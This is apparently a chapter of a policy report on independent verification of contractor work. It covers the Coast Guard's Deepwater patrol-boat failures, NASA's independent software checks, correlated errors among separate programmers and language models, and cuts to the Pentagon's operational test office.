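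Deepwater was a plan to replace or modernise the ships, aircraft and communications that the Coast Guard uses far from shore. The Congressional Research Service (2007) called it the largest and most complex purchase in the Coast Guard's history, with 91 new cutters (larger vessels), 124 small craft and 244 aircraft. By then the expected cost had risen from $17 billion to about $24 billion.

### A contractor as lead system integrator

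In June 2002 the Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems (ICGS), a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, as its lead system integrator, a company that designs, builds and connects the parts of a large purchase on the government's behalf. According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2008), it did so partly because it lacked the expertise to run so large a purchase itself. The Coast Guard set broad goals, such as being able to intercept illegal immigrants, and ICGS turned them into specifications for particular ships and aircraft. ICGS priced these as a package, and the Coast Guard could not reject individual items. ICGS was also responsible for drafting the task orders for its own work.

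A single integrator could put the same electronics on every vessel, which would help ships and aircraft share information. But Michael DeKort, Lockheed's former lead engineer for Deepwater's electronics, told Congress that if the contract required common equipment, an unsuitable radio or antenna on the first boats would go onto every later ship.

### Thirteen extra feet

The Coast Guard planned to lengthen 49 of its 110-foot patrol boats to 123 feet as a stopgap until a new class arrived. Bollinger, the Louisiana shipyard that had built the boats, did the work as a subcontractor and added the 13 feet at the stern. A longer boat bends more as it crosses waves, so its hull has to be stiffer. Engineers express a hull's resistance to bending as its section modulus, in cubic inches. The minimum for these boats came from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), an independent body that sets shipbuilding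 standards.

The US government later sued Bollinger. *USA v. Bollinger Shipyards, Inc., et al* (US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 2014) summarises the government's account of the calculations.

| Section modulus (cubic inches) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|
| 7,152 | Bollinger's estimate before the contract, which assumed thicker plating than the boats had |
| 5,232 | Highest of three runs in August 2002; Bollinger reported this one to the Coast Guard |
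| 3,113 | ABS minimum |
| 3,037 | Middle run, which Bollinger used in an internal draft |
| 2,836 | Lowest run |
| 2,615 | True value, which Bollinger calculated after a boat had buckled |

Coast Guard officials had asked about the strength of the design as early as September 2000, and Bollinger reassured them with the figure of 7,152. In August 2002 an ABS official offered the company a confidential review. Bollinger's chief executive worried in an email that ABS would persuade the Coast Guard to require one, and that "the result is we BLOW the program". The company declined. At about the same time it ran the calculation three times, with some wrong inputs each time. In the run that gave 5,232, one input was 16,000 times too large.

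Bollinger certified that this figure met the ABS standard. When Coast Guard officials asked about the drop from 7,152, the company promised that ABS would review the calculation. In December it told them that it had engaged ABS to do so, but ABS never reviewed the calculation.

No court decided whether any of this was deliberate. The trial judge thought the email most naturally expressed a wish to take part in any review, and dismissed the case. The appeal judges had to decide only whether the government's reading was plausible. They found that it was and revived the case. Bollinger then settled for $8.5 million, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bollinger Shipyards Agrees to Settle False Claims Act Suit* describes the claims as "allegations only".

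Intent matters less for verification than it did for the lawsuit. An innocent typing error would have passed just as easily, because the only company that ran the numbers stood to lose money from a bad result. The Coast Guard owned the boats, so its engineers could have measured the plating and repeated the calculation without much difficulty. An outside tester of a satellite network has no equivalent way to recover a dropped report.

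### The Navy's $42,000 review

A US Navy unit that designs small combat vessels had worked on a similar extension, from 170 to 179 feet, and those craft had cracked. In August and September 2002 the unit also warned the Coast Guard that the planned conversion had a high risk of failure, and it told Bollinger soon afterwards. Scott Sampson, who worked at the unit at the time, described these warnings at a congressional hearing (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Compliance with Requirements of the Coast Guard's Deepwater Contract*, 2007).

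Debu Ghosh, who ran the Coast Guard's boat engineering branch, wanted a Navy unit to review the conversions. For $42,000, the unit would have provided 14 days of support at the shipyard and an analysis of how the two versions would behave at sea. The Deepwater office would not fund the review, which would have cost a small fraction of the roughly $78 million the Coast Guard eventually spent on the conversions (Insurance Journal, 2015). Ghosh testified that he could get no support because the contract was performance-based, which made the contractor solely responsible for the design. That arrangement may determine who pays for a failure, but it does not prevent one.

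Bollinger delivered the first boat, the *Matagorda*, in March 2004. In September its side and deck buckled in waves of four to six feet. The Coast Guard had already accepted four boats when it learned the true strength of the hull, and it accepted four more because it believed reinforcement would work. ICGS had straps welded along the sides, which brought the hulls above the ABS minimum, but the hulls still deformed. The Coast Guard stopped using all eight boats in November 2006 and revoked its acceptance of them in May 2007.

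Ghosh thought that the Navy would have recommended much the same reinforcement, so its review would not have produced a sound boat. He had since hired outside consultants under six contracts, and they could not identify the exact cause. He suspected the aluminium deck and an engine-room opening that the extension had left closer to the middle of the hull. He also said that the industry rules of the time did not require a buckling calculation for so short a boat. An honest certificate might therefore have been accurate even though the boat buckled, because verifying that a design meets the rules does not validate that it will work in service.

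With a correct figure in 2002, the Coast Guard might still have cancelled the conversion before paying for eight boats, because Bollinger's chief executive had written that having to rebuild the hulls could make the whole project uneconomical. The Coast Guard needed a trial at sea to discover the remaining fault. Ghosh agreed, when a congressman asked him, that it would have been wiser to convert one boat and test it first.

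### Radios, cables and cameras

DeKort spent more than two years trying to get Lockheed and the Coast Guard to fix faults in the boats' electronics. In February 2006 he complained to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the Coast Guard's parent department. The inspector general's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) upheld two of his four complaints.

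One problem was that about 85 cables on each boat did not meet the contract's requirement that new cables give off little smoke in a fire. ICGS certified that they did, and at least four boats had the wrong cables before the Coast Guard approved an exception. The danger may have been small, since some of the cables were phone cords and others ran up the mast, and the admiral in charge of Deepwater later considered the exception appropriate. But the Coast Guard had approved it without finding out how flammable or toxic the cables were.

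The more serious complaint was about equipment on deck. ICGS certified that this equipment met the contract's requirements for weather and sea conditions, although 30 components on the patrol boats and 12 on their small launches either did not meet them or had never been tested against them. On the *Matagorda*'s form, the contractor wrote that no weather requirement applied and that certification was "not really beneficial", even though the same form cited the military standard that set the weather limits.

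The Coast Guard did not learn of the problem until July 2005, after it had accepted seven boats. The contractor then argued that the boats would probably never meet such weather. By then they were all stationed at Key West, Florida, but only because their hulls were too weak for the other coasts where the Coast Guard had planned to use them.

DeKort told the House committee how one of these faults came to light. Lockheed had bought radios that were not weatherproof for the open launches, and he had spent months trying to have them replaced. It happened to rain on the day the Coast Guard tested the first launch, and several radios shorted out. Lockheed then went back to the original model. The certificates had not revealed the fault, and the launch would probably have passed on a dry day.

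The other two complaints failed because the contract required so little. DeKort said the cameras guarding the boats in port left blind spots, and the inspector general agreed. But the contract required only a surveillance system, without specifying how much it had to cover. DeKort also feared that cheaply shielded cables would leak classified signals. The contract required shielded cable but not the better, braided kind, and tests on two boats showed that the cables were not a source of leaks.

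A Navy command, rather than the contractor, took the measurements in those tests, and a Coast Guard official decided whether a boat could handle classified traffic. According to Joe Michel, the Coast Guard's lead electronics engineer on the project, the *Matagorda* failed its first visual and instrument checks. Approval took months of corrections, and the Coast Guard waived some visual faults on later boats.

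| Part of the boat | Who certified it | Check from outside the contractor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull strength | Bollinger | ABS review promised but never done | True strength 16% below the minimum |
| Low-smoke cables | ICGS | Coast Guard ruling, after at least four boats had the cables | About 85 substandard cables on each boat |
| Deck electronics | ICGS | None before delivery | 30 components substandard or untested |
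| Secure communications | The Coast Guard | Navy measurements | Failed at first, approved after corrections |

### Self-certification, staffing and changing requirements

False certificates allowed the faults onto the boats, but the Coast Guard had the deck-equipment forms in its files. The DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that anyone who reviewed them would have noticed the problem. Few people had time to review the forms. Cathy Martindale, the contracting officer for the *Matagorda*, told the House committee that she had been solely responsible for the patrol boats and three other vessel programmes. She thought the work needed five contracting officers, each with two or three specialists.

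More staff would have helped with the paperwork but probably would not have prevented the problems with the hulls. Ghosh had recognised that risk, and Michel had independently reached many of the same conclusions as DeKort. Both were qualified and spoke up, but Ghosh had no money for a review and neither man could stop a delivery. In a 2004 report, GAO found that the teams overseeing ICGS were understaffed and had high turnover. It also found that the first-year evaluation scores left out comments from the specialist who monitored the ships. Those evaluations helped determine the contractor's fees and whether it won an extension, so an engineer's criticism had little effect on either.

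Changing requirements contributed very little to the patrol-boat failure. The required minimum hull strength stayed the same throughout. The contractor claimed that the Coast Guard had clarified the weather rules only after the boats were built, but the inspector general found that the contract had clearly defined them.

New requirements mattered much more for the National Security Cutter, the largest of the new ships. The Coast Guard signed the Deepwater contract knowing that the attacks of September 2001 would change its missions. According to GAO's *Status of Selected Aspects of the Coast Guard's Deepwater Program* (2008), the cost of the first three cutters roughly doubled. New requirements added about $196 million to an initial $865 million, and Hurricane Katrina, inflation and management decisions added much of the rest. An independent certifier would not have prevented those increases,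 but independent review did matter for the design. A Navy analysis found that the ship was unlikely to last its intended 30 years, and the Coast Guard chose to reinforce the first two ships later so that production could continue.

Other parts of Deepwater went better. In 2007 GAO reported that seven of the ten classes of new or upgraded ships and aircraft were on or ahead of schedule. But on-time delivery is weak evidence of quality. Another GAO report that year listed the first eight launches as delivered on time, even though they had 12 substandard or untested components.

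### The Coast Guard takes back the role

In April 2007 the Coast Guard's commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, announced that the service would take over as lead integrator and could buy ships outside the ICGS contract. The service also strengthened its technical authority, the officers who decide whether a design is acceptable. Rear Admiral Gary Blore, who ran Deepwater, told the House committee that he would now defer to the chief engineer on whether to accept a waiver, and to another admiral on electronics. Blore, who was under pressure to deliver ships on time, therefore no longer decided which faults were acceptable.

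The Coast Guard promised to rely less on self-certification and to settle waivers before contractors installed anything. It gave ABS a larger role in checking hulls. ABS had no experience with electronics, so the Navy would continue to test them.

Outside review soon prevented another expensive mistake. ICGS had proposed 58 new patrol boats with composite hulls for about $3.2 billion. The Coast Guard had spent $35 million on the design when a third party concluded that the material was unlikely to last 35 years in service. Coast Guard officials recommended against going ahead, then sought competing bids for a patrol boat based on a design already on the market.

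John Mica, the senior Republican on the House committee, doubted that the Coast Guard had the people to manage the work itself. He was partly right. In June 2008 GAO found that accountability had improved, but that almost 20% of acquisition posts were vacant and contractors were filling key roles such as cost estimating. The Coast Guard now managed each ship and aircraft as a separate project, which made overspending easier to see. But it still had no plan for buying the communications that connected them, although connecting them had been one of the main reasons for hiring an integrator. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2009) reported that the service was still behind in applying its own acquisition procedures.

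### Future Combat Systems and the limits on integrators

The Army gave contractors a similar role in Future Combat Systems, which ran from 2003 to 2009. Boeing and SAIC, a defence services company, were the lead integrators for a planned family of armoured vehicles, drones, sensors and launchers connected by a single network. The Army began with an other transaction agreement, the contract form it later used for the NGC2 prototypes, and switched to an ordinary contract after criticism in Congress. The estimated cost grew from about $92 billion to about $160 billion. Defence Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion.

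Future Combat Systems provides less evidence about self-certification than Deepwater does, because most of its equipment never reached the certification stage. Its main troubles were immature technology and a concept that the war in Iraq undermined. Crews in its light vehicles were supposed to survive largely by knowing where the enemy was, which is little help against a hidden roadside bomb. It shared one weakness with Deepwater. Army officials and the integrator worked so closely in joint teams that congressional auditors questioned whether the Army could still judge the integrator's work independently.

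Congress restricted the use of private lead integrators in three steps. In 2006 it barred a company acting as lead integrator on a major Pentagon system from having a direct financial interest in building any part of that system. The Pentagon could make exceptions, for example if it certified that the company had won the work in a competition and that the Pentagon had guarded against conflicts of interest. Under a 2008 act, from October 2010 the Pentagon could give new lead-integrator contracts only to companies already doing that job on the system in question. In 2010 Congress told the Coast Guard to stop using private lead integrators as well.

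These limits could still allow a single-supplier chain. Under the 2008 act, a prime contractor counted as a lead integrator if the Pentagon did not expect it to do a substantial part of the work, or if its main job was to help the government with buying decisions. A company that builds most of what it sells, as SpaceX does with its satellites, would probably fall outside that definition. The limits also applied to one major system at a time, so they did not address a company that wins separate awards for the sensors, the network and the AI model. Because they covered contracts, they may not have applied to other transaction agreements.

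They also did not change how evidence was handled. Even if Congress had banned ICGS's role before the Coast Guard signed anything, Bollinger could still have certified its own hull, because it was a subcontractor reporting on its own work.

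## NASA's independent software checks

The Deepwater office could prevent an outside review of the patrol boats by declining to pay $42,000 for it. NASA has taken most such decisions away from its project managers. Its permanent independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme has its own staff and budget and checks the software of the agency's most critical missions. The programme covers spacecraft rather than weapons, and its method assumes software that people have specified and written, so only part of that method applies to AI.

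### From the Challenger accident to West Virginia

The programme grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Software did not cause the accident, but the presidential commission that investigated it found many weaknesses in how NASA managed safety. In 1988 a National Research Council panel learned that the company that wrote the Shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. The panel wanted "entities separate from" the Shuttle programme to do this work, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit of the verification programme's spending.

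NASA hired a separate contractor to check the Shuttle's software but let the Shuttle office control the contractor's budget and instructions. By 1992 the office planned to end the checks, arguing that they did not reduce risk enough to justify the cost. The checks cost $3.2 million a year, about 3% of what NASA spent on developing and assuring the software. The National Research Council committee that reviewed the Shuttle's software disagreed with the office, and NASA kept the checks.

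The committee concluded that the contractor had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. A board within the Shuttle programme controlled which functions the contractor could investigate. A flight in May 1992 showed the danger of a narrow remit. The shuttle Endeavour was trying to reach a satellite in need of repair, but the routine that calculated its approach failed to reach a solution because one part of the software stored numbers more precisely than another. Ground controllers sent up a value that worked, and the crew narrowly avoided abandoning the rescue. The routine was classed as non-critical, and the committee wanted the checkers to cover some such functions too.

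Congress had already set aside money in 1991 for a separate checking centre in West Virginia, which opened in Fairmont in 1994. According to SpaceNews, Fairmont was chosen largely because of Robert Byrd, the West Virginia senator who chaired the Senate's spending committee. The choice was more political than technical, but it put the analysts some distance from the NASA centres that build and fly spacecraft.

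### Funding and reporting lines

NASA places the programme administratively under Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, while the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance guides its work. In 2014 the programme had 273 staff, 224 of them contractors, and Congress required NASA to spend at least $39.1 million on it that year.

| Feature | Kind of independence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts take no part in building the software and form their own understanding of the problem | Technical | They work largely from documents that the developer supplies |
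| The safety office guides the programme, and analysts choose what to examine | Managerial | Goddard, its administrative home, also runs missions |
| The programme has its own budget | Financial | NASA's leaders and Congress set the total, which can fall short |

These arrangements protect analysts from the project they are checking, but not from agency-wide pressure. The project managers, the safety office and the analysts all work for NASA's leaders, who may badly want to meet a launch date. The Army's reviewer of the NGC2 network was in a similar position.

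### Checking the software step by step

Each year the chief engineer's office asks every NASA centre what software it is developing. The office picks the projects where failure is most likely and would do the most harm, and a board led by the head of safety recommends which of them to fund.

The analysts then choose which functions to check within each project, rating them by the impact and likelihood of failure. "We never look at all the software associated with the mission," Bill Jackson of the IV&V programme said in *Bill Jackson*, a Tech Briefs interview. The analysts also write a plan that covers, among other things, which of the developer's files they may see and how they will get access to proprietary or classified material. When one firm supplies both the AI and its data infrastructure, these access terms would probably be the most important part of the plan.

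From then on, the analysts follow the software through its development. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) sets out what they should establish at each stage. The last column of the table applies these stages to the aircraft-labelling software from the cargo plane example.

| Stage | What the analysts check | A fault they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The chosen solution rests on no false assumptions, and reused software suits its new job | The software assumes that every civilian plane broadcasts its identity |
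| Requirements | They are correct, complete and testable, and make sense as a set | No requirement limits how old a position may be |
| Design | It covers every requirement and adds nothing extra | The screen has no room for the age of a position |
| Code | It follows the design, in bad conditions as well as good ones | The program treats a missing time as the current time |
| Tests | They include rare and invalid inputs, and any simulator is accurate enough | The simulator never drops a report |
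| Operation | Updates and faults in service have no unexpected effects | An update to the satellites' clocks shifts every track |

The analysts ask NASA's three questions at every stage. For the aircraft software, these are whether it will label a military transport correctly, avoid putting a chartered cargo plane on a target list, and handle late or missing reports.

The National Research Council committee found that the Shuttle's developers paid little attention to the third question in their own inspections. It cited a NASA-sponsored study of Shuttle software errors that found rare conditions were the leading cause of problems late in testing. Handling these conditions better earlier could have prevented more than half of all failures and more than two-thirds of the most severe ones.

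An analyst who finds a fault reports it in a formal memorandum. Colleagues give the two most serious grades of issue an extra review before the project receives them, and the programme tracks every issue until someone closes it. If the developer disputes a finding, the analysts must support it with evidence. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook, recommends agreeing in advance on who will hear unresolved disagreements. Unlike the Army's reviewer, the analysts only give advice and cannot refuse permission to operate. If managers accept a risk instead of fixing a fault, NASA's rules require them to record that decision and the assumptions behind it.

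Sometimes NASA lets the company that builds the software hire the checkers. Because the checkers' contract is then with the company, NASA may create another team to oversee the checking. The handbook warns that without specific contract language on sharing information, NASA is "at the mercy of" the checkers and the company's liaison officer. It suggests watching for checkers who keep asking for the same access, a growing number of unresolved issues, and meetings that exclude the oversight team. A military buyer could look for the same signs in a chain of contractors.

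### What the programme costs and what it has missed

In 2014 NASA selected 17 projects for independent checks but could pay for only 13. An extra $7.8 million from Congress paid for four of those 13, or roughly $2 million per project.

The programme could have afforded to check more projects. In 2013 about a third of its $37.5 million went on facilities and running costs. Over 20 years NASA had paid $82.8 million to operate and maintain a building owned by a university corporation, including nearly $1 million for a new roof, although it had no legal obligation to pay. The inspector general estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years, enough to check about one more project a year.

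At least one satellite that missed the checks later needed a software change in orbit. In 2009 NASA identified the software of TDRS-K, which relays data from other spacecraft, as a candidate for the programme but lacked the money to include it. The project arranged extra checks by people who had not written the software, but they were not managerially or financially independent. After launch, noise from a gyroscope interfered with the satellite's operations in orbit, and controllers had to send up the change. The inspector general could not be certain that the programme would have caught the fault, but its analysts had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function.

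An earlier audit found that some projects had never been considered for independent checks, which meant they could not be selected on the basis of risk. According to SpaceRef's summary of the audit, *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003), NASA did not give the West Virginia centre a complete list of its software projects, so staff searched the agency's websites for them. The contract for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of NASA's planetary probes, left out the requirement for independent checks. A $72 million laboratory for the International Space Station was assessed only after the auditors raised it, and its managers then agreed that it needed the checks.

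The benefits are harder to measure than the costs, since NASA cannot fly the same mission with and without the checks. The National Research Council committee called the Shuttle checks "valuable and effective", and the handbook reports that new tools and perspectives exposed serious issues in the Shuttle and the Space Station well after they had entered service. These are informed judgments, but at 3% of the Shuttle's software budget, the checks would not have needed to prevent many failures to be worth paying for.

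### Separate programmers with the same mistakes

Even fully separate teams can make the same mistakes. The best-known test of this is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They examined N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the vote should remove nearly every error.

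Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile defence system, working from one specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to read radar data, apply 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all of them ran on the same million cases.

The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 of the cases at least two versions failed together, and in two cases eight did. If version *i* fails with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same case is:

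$$P(\text{two or more fail}) = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

The first product is the chance that no version fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson measured, the formula predicts about 127 joint failures in a million cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but the actual number was ten times higher.

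Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared angles by comparing their cosines, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the reference point can be at the end or in the middle. The shared faults that the experimenters examined first all involved programs from both universities, so attending different universities did not prevent them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make similar mistakes.

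The Knight and Leveson experiment used students, a single problem and programs of about 1,000 lines at most. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A later experiment with 20 versions, reported in *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, found less overlap. Fewer than 12% of its 61 faults were correlated, and most of those were trivial. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

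*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Changing the language made little difference. Shape of Code counted about 425 joint failures among the Pascal programs alone, and almost the same number among the Python programs and among the Rust programs.

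Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of all possible groups of three had no failures. But the remaining groups averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program, and a buyer would not know in advance which kind of group it had.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson, who had used the same document, thought ambiguity caused none of the shared faults they examined. Either way, checkers who all start from the same document can repeat its errors, which is a good reason for NASA's analysts to examine the concept and requirements before they look at any code.

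### When language models agree on a wrong answer

Having one AI model check another is less useful the more often the two make the same mistakes. Military buyers may still be drawn to this kind of review because it is cheap and fast. Maven has used both Claude and Grok, so either could review the other's summaries.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore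 get less independence than one who picks two less accurate ones.

The 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the beta of the common-cause calculation. Suppose two models each read 1,000 site reports and both misread the same 50. If they make the same mistake on 60% of those, 30 errors pass the comparison and the other 20 show up as disagreements. If each model instead chose at random among three wrong answers, only about 17 would pass.

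Adding more models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so correct answers were sometimes outvoted. A human reviewer with access to other sources might have done better, which suggests using disagreements between models to decide what people should review.

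Confidence scores do not reliably expose shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested got six of 46 questions wrong, and the errors shared by models from two companies had high confidence scores on average. The sample is too small to establish how common this is.

AI judges also misgrade other models in ways that matter for procurement. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models by comparing answers, the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models. An AI checker should therefore be tested against ground truth before anyone relies on its grades.

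All these results come from language models, mostly answering multiple-choice questions. They may overstate the overlap in errors on tasks with more ways to be wrong, and they don't cover the vision models that detect launchers or the software that labels radar tracks. The vision models could still share errors if their developers trained them on the same images.

### Checking a model without a complete specification

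NASA's analysts can trace a requirement to a part of the design, then to code, then to a test. They can't do this with a learned model. Nobody can write a complete list of what makes a radar track military, so engineers train a model on examples instead. Training produces a huge set of numbers, none of which implements a particular requirement. If the model confuses two types of plane, a reviewer can't trace the error to a specific line, as they could if ordinary code mishandled a missing timestamp.

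Much of the method still works, because choosing what to check by risk, keeping the checkers independent and tracking issues until they are closed do not depend on how the software was made. Most of a targeting system is also ordinary code, such as the programs that join tracks, hide low-confidence detections or display the age of a position. NASA's definition of software includes data that affects how a program behaves. Under that definition, analysts would have had to check the outdated record of the school in Minab.

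Requirements for the model itself have to take a different form. The buyer can specify the conditions of use and the acceptable error rate in each, rather than rules for recognising a launcher. A requirement might allow the model to miss 5% of launchers in clear weather and 10% in snow. A single average error rate would be a poor requirement, as Maven's early results in snow showed.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest other checks for learned systems, covering the data, the model, the developer's processes and the finished product. Testers can check whether incoming data has drifted from the training data and how the model handles extreme cases. They can also test calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches its results. For example, about 94 in 100 of the tracks that the software labels "military transport, 94%" should be military transports.

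Testers of ordinary code can aim to cover every requirement, but tests of a learned model only support an estimate of how often it fails. If a model makes no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If Maven had that error rate, about ten of its 1,000 recommendations an hour would be wrong. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and testers would need that many for each condition they care about.

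Two parts of NASA's practice transfer badly to AI models. When a programmer changes one module, analysts can work out which other parts depend on it and recheck those. Retraining a model can change its answer to any input, so testers have to rerun the whole set of cases. NASA's second question, whether the software will avoid doing what it should not, is much harder to answer for a model, because testers can search for unwanted behaviour but nobody can list every kind in advance.

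Independent checkers of a learned model therefore depend less on the developer's documents and more on many realistic test cases with known answers. If the developer trained the model on those cases, the results will look better than the model's performance in service. A developer that also owns the satellites that collected the cases may already have trained the model on them, and outsiders would need its training records to find out.

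## The Pentagon's operational test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or operational test office, has more legal power than NASA's software analysts, who can advise a project but cannot stop it. It oversees operational tests, in which typical users try out a system in realistic combat conditions. Because the office works across all the services, it is the obvious body to test a targeting chain whose satellites, network and software belong to different programmes. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered about three-quarters of its civilian posts cut.

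### What the law gives the office

Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in combat in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) and other members of Congress.

Under section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the president appoints a civilian director, whom the Senate must confirm. The president can dismiss the director but has to tell both houses of Congress why. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can give opinions directly to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval. The director sends an annual report to the secretary and Congress at the same time, which makes it harder for the secretary to soften it before Congress sees it.

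The director has the right to see "all records and data in the Department of Defense" that the job requires, and may send observers to any operational test. Since 2018 the right of access has explicitly covered simulations, including the evidence that they are accurate. But the wording covers data inside the Pentagon, so if a satellite network loses a report and only SpaceX's computers record the loss, the director's access probably depends on whether the contract requires SpaceX to hand over the record.

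The office has the most influence just before full production. Under section 4171, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. Low-rate production is a first batch, often about a tenth of the planned total. The director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The secretary can still order full production after a bad report, as happened with the F-35 fighter, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

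Employees of a contractor that worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and simulations alone do not count as operational testing, according to a summary of the section in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*. The first rule would stop SpaceX from running the operational test of its own satellites. In IEEE's terms, the office has a good deal of managerial independence but less financial independence, because each programme pays for its own tests.

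### Who runs which tests

Manufacturers and programme offices run developmental tests, which compare a prototype with its specification. The director may advise on these tests but may not take charge of them. To test the aircraft software, the developer's engineers might replay recorded tracks and count how many it labels wrongly.

Each service has an agency for operational tests, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which reported on the NGC2 exercises. Its testers might have ordinary operators use the software during an exercise, with real network delays, and record their decisions. The operational test office approves the test plan and judges the results. It could require the plan to include some tracks that arrive 40 seconds late.

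The office also oversees live-fire tests, which measure how much damage a weapon does and how well a vehicle or aircraft survives being hit.

According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies in the year to September 2025. It rejected one of each because the programmes lacked the resources to show that their simulations were accurate. It assessed the testing of 26 systems and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Some of the limits it reported, such as networks closed to cyber testers, would matter a great deal in a single-supplier chain.

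### The cuts and the 2026 audit

Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), left the office with 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It also limited the office to one senior executive and gave contracting officers seven days to end its contractor support. Hegseth put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge. In March 2026 Quade was still only performing the director's duties, so the office had gone at least nine months without the Senate-confirmed director the law provides for.

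In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, Congress's auditors at GAO found that the smaller staff limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Staff said they had taken on more programmes, some in fields where they had no expertise. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that electronic warfare was one of those fields.

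Press reports give very different sizes for the cut because they count different things.

| Before | After | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 30, then 45 | Authorized civilian posts, whether or not anyone held them |
| 106 | Not reported | Civilian posts that someone held |
| 94 | 46 | Staff: 82 civilians and 12 military before; 30 civilians, 15 military and one senior executive after |
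| 100 to 200 | None at first | Contract staff |

The first row shows a cut of 76% and the third a cut of 51%, so "three-quarters" and "more than half" can both be right. The 106 comes from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, and the 94 from a defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The two counts of civilians, 106 and 82, differ, possibly because GAO included administrative staff and the official did not.

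The office was back up to 45 civilian posts by September 2025 and still had 45 in January 2026. The recovery was uneven. GAO lists nine posts for space and strategic warfare, down from 14 before the cuts, and nine for cyber assessment, down from ten. Land warfare, which presumably covers Army networks such as NGC2, had five posts, down from 19.

The list of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, or because the office combined entries. The office removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The fall from 251 programmes to 152 that critics often cite covers only oversight of operational testing. The 173 also includes programmes that the office still oversees only for live-fire tests.

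According to the audit, the office's staff also lost access to their central store of test data for about two months when Hegseth's order stopped contract work. The store is part of a system that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, manages under contract. The institute doesn't make weapons, so it had no reason to hide a bad result, but the staff's legal right to see every record was of little use while they could not open the database. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data store.

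GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. Much of its evidence about the risk comes from staff who had taken over departed colleagues' work, so they had some reason to stress the damage. But they also knew best which programmes nobody was following any more, and an audit after one year would not reveal a fault that nobody had looked for.

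### The Pentagon's case for a smaller office

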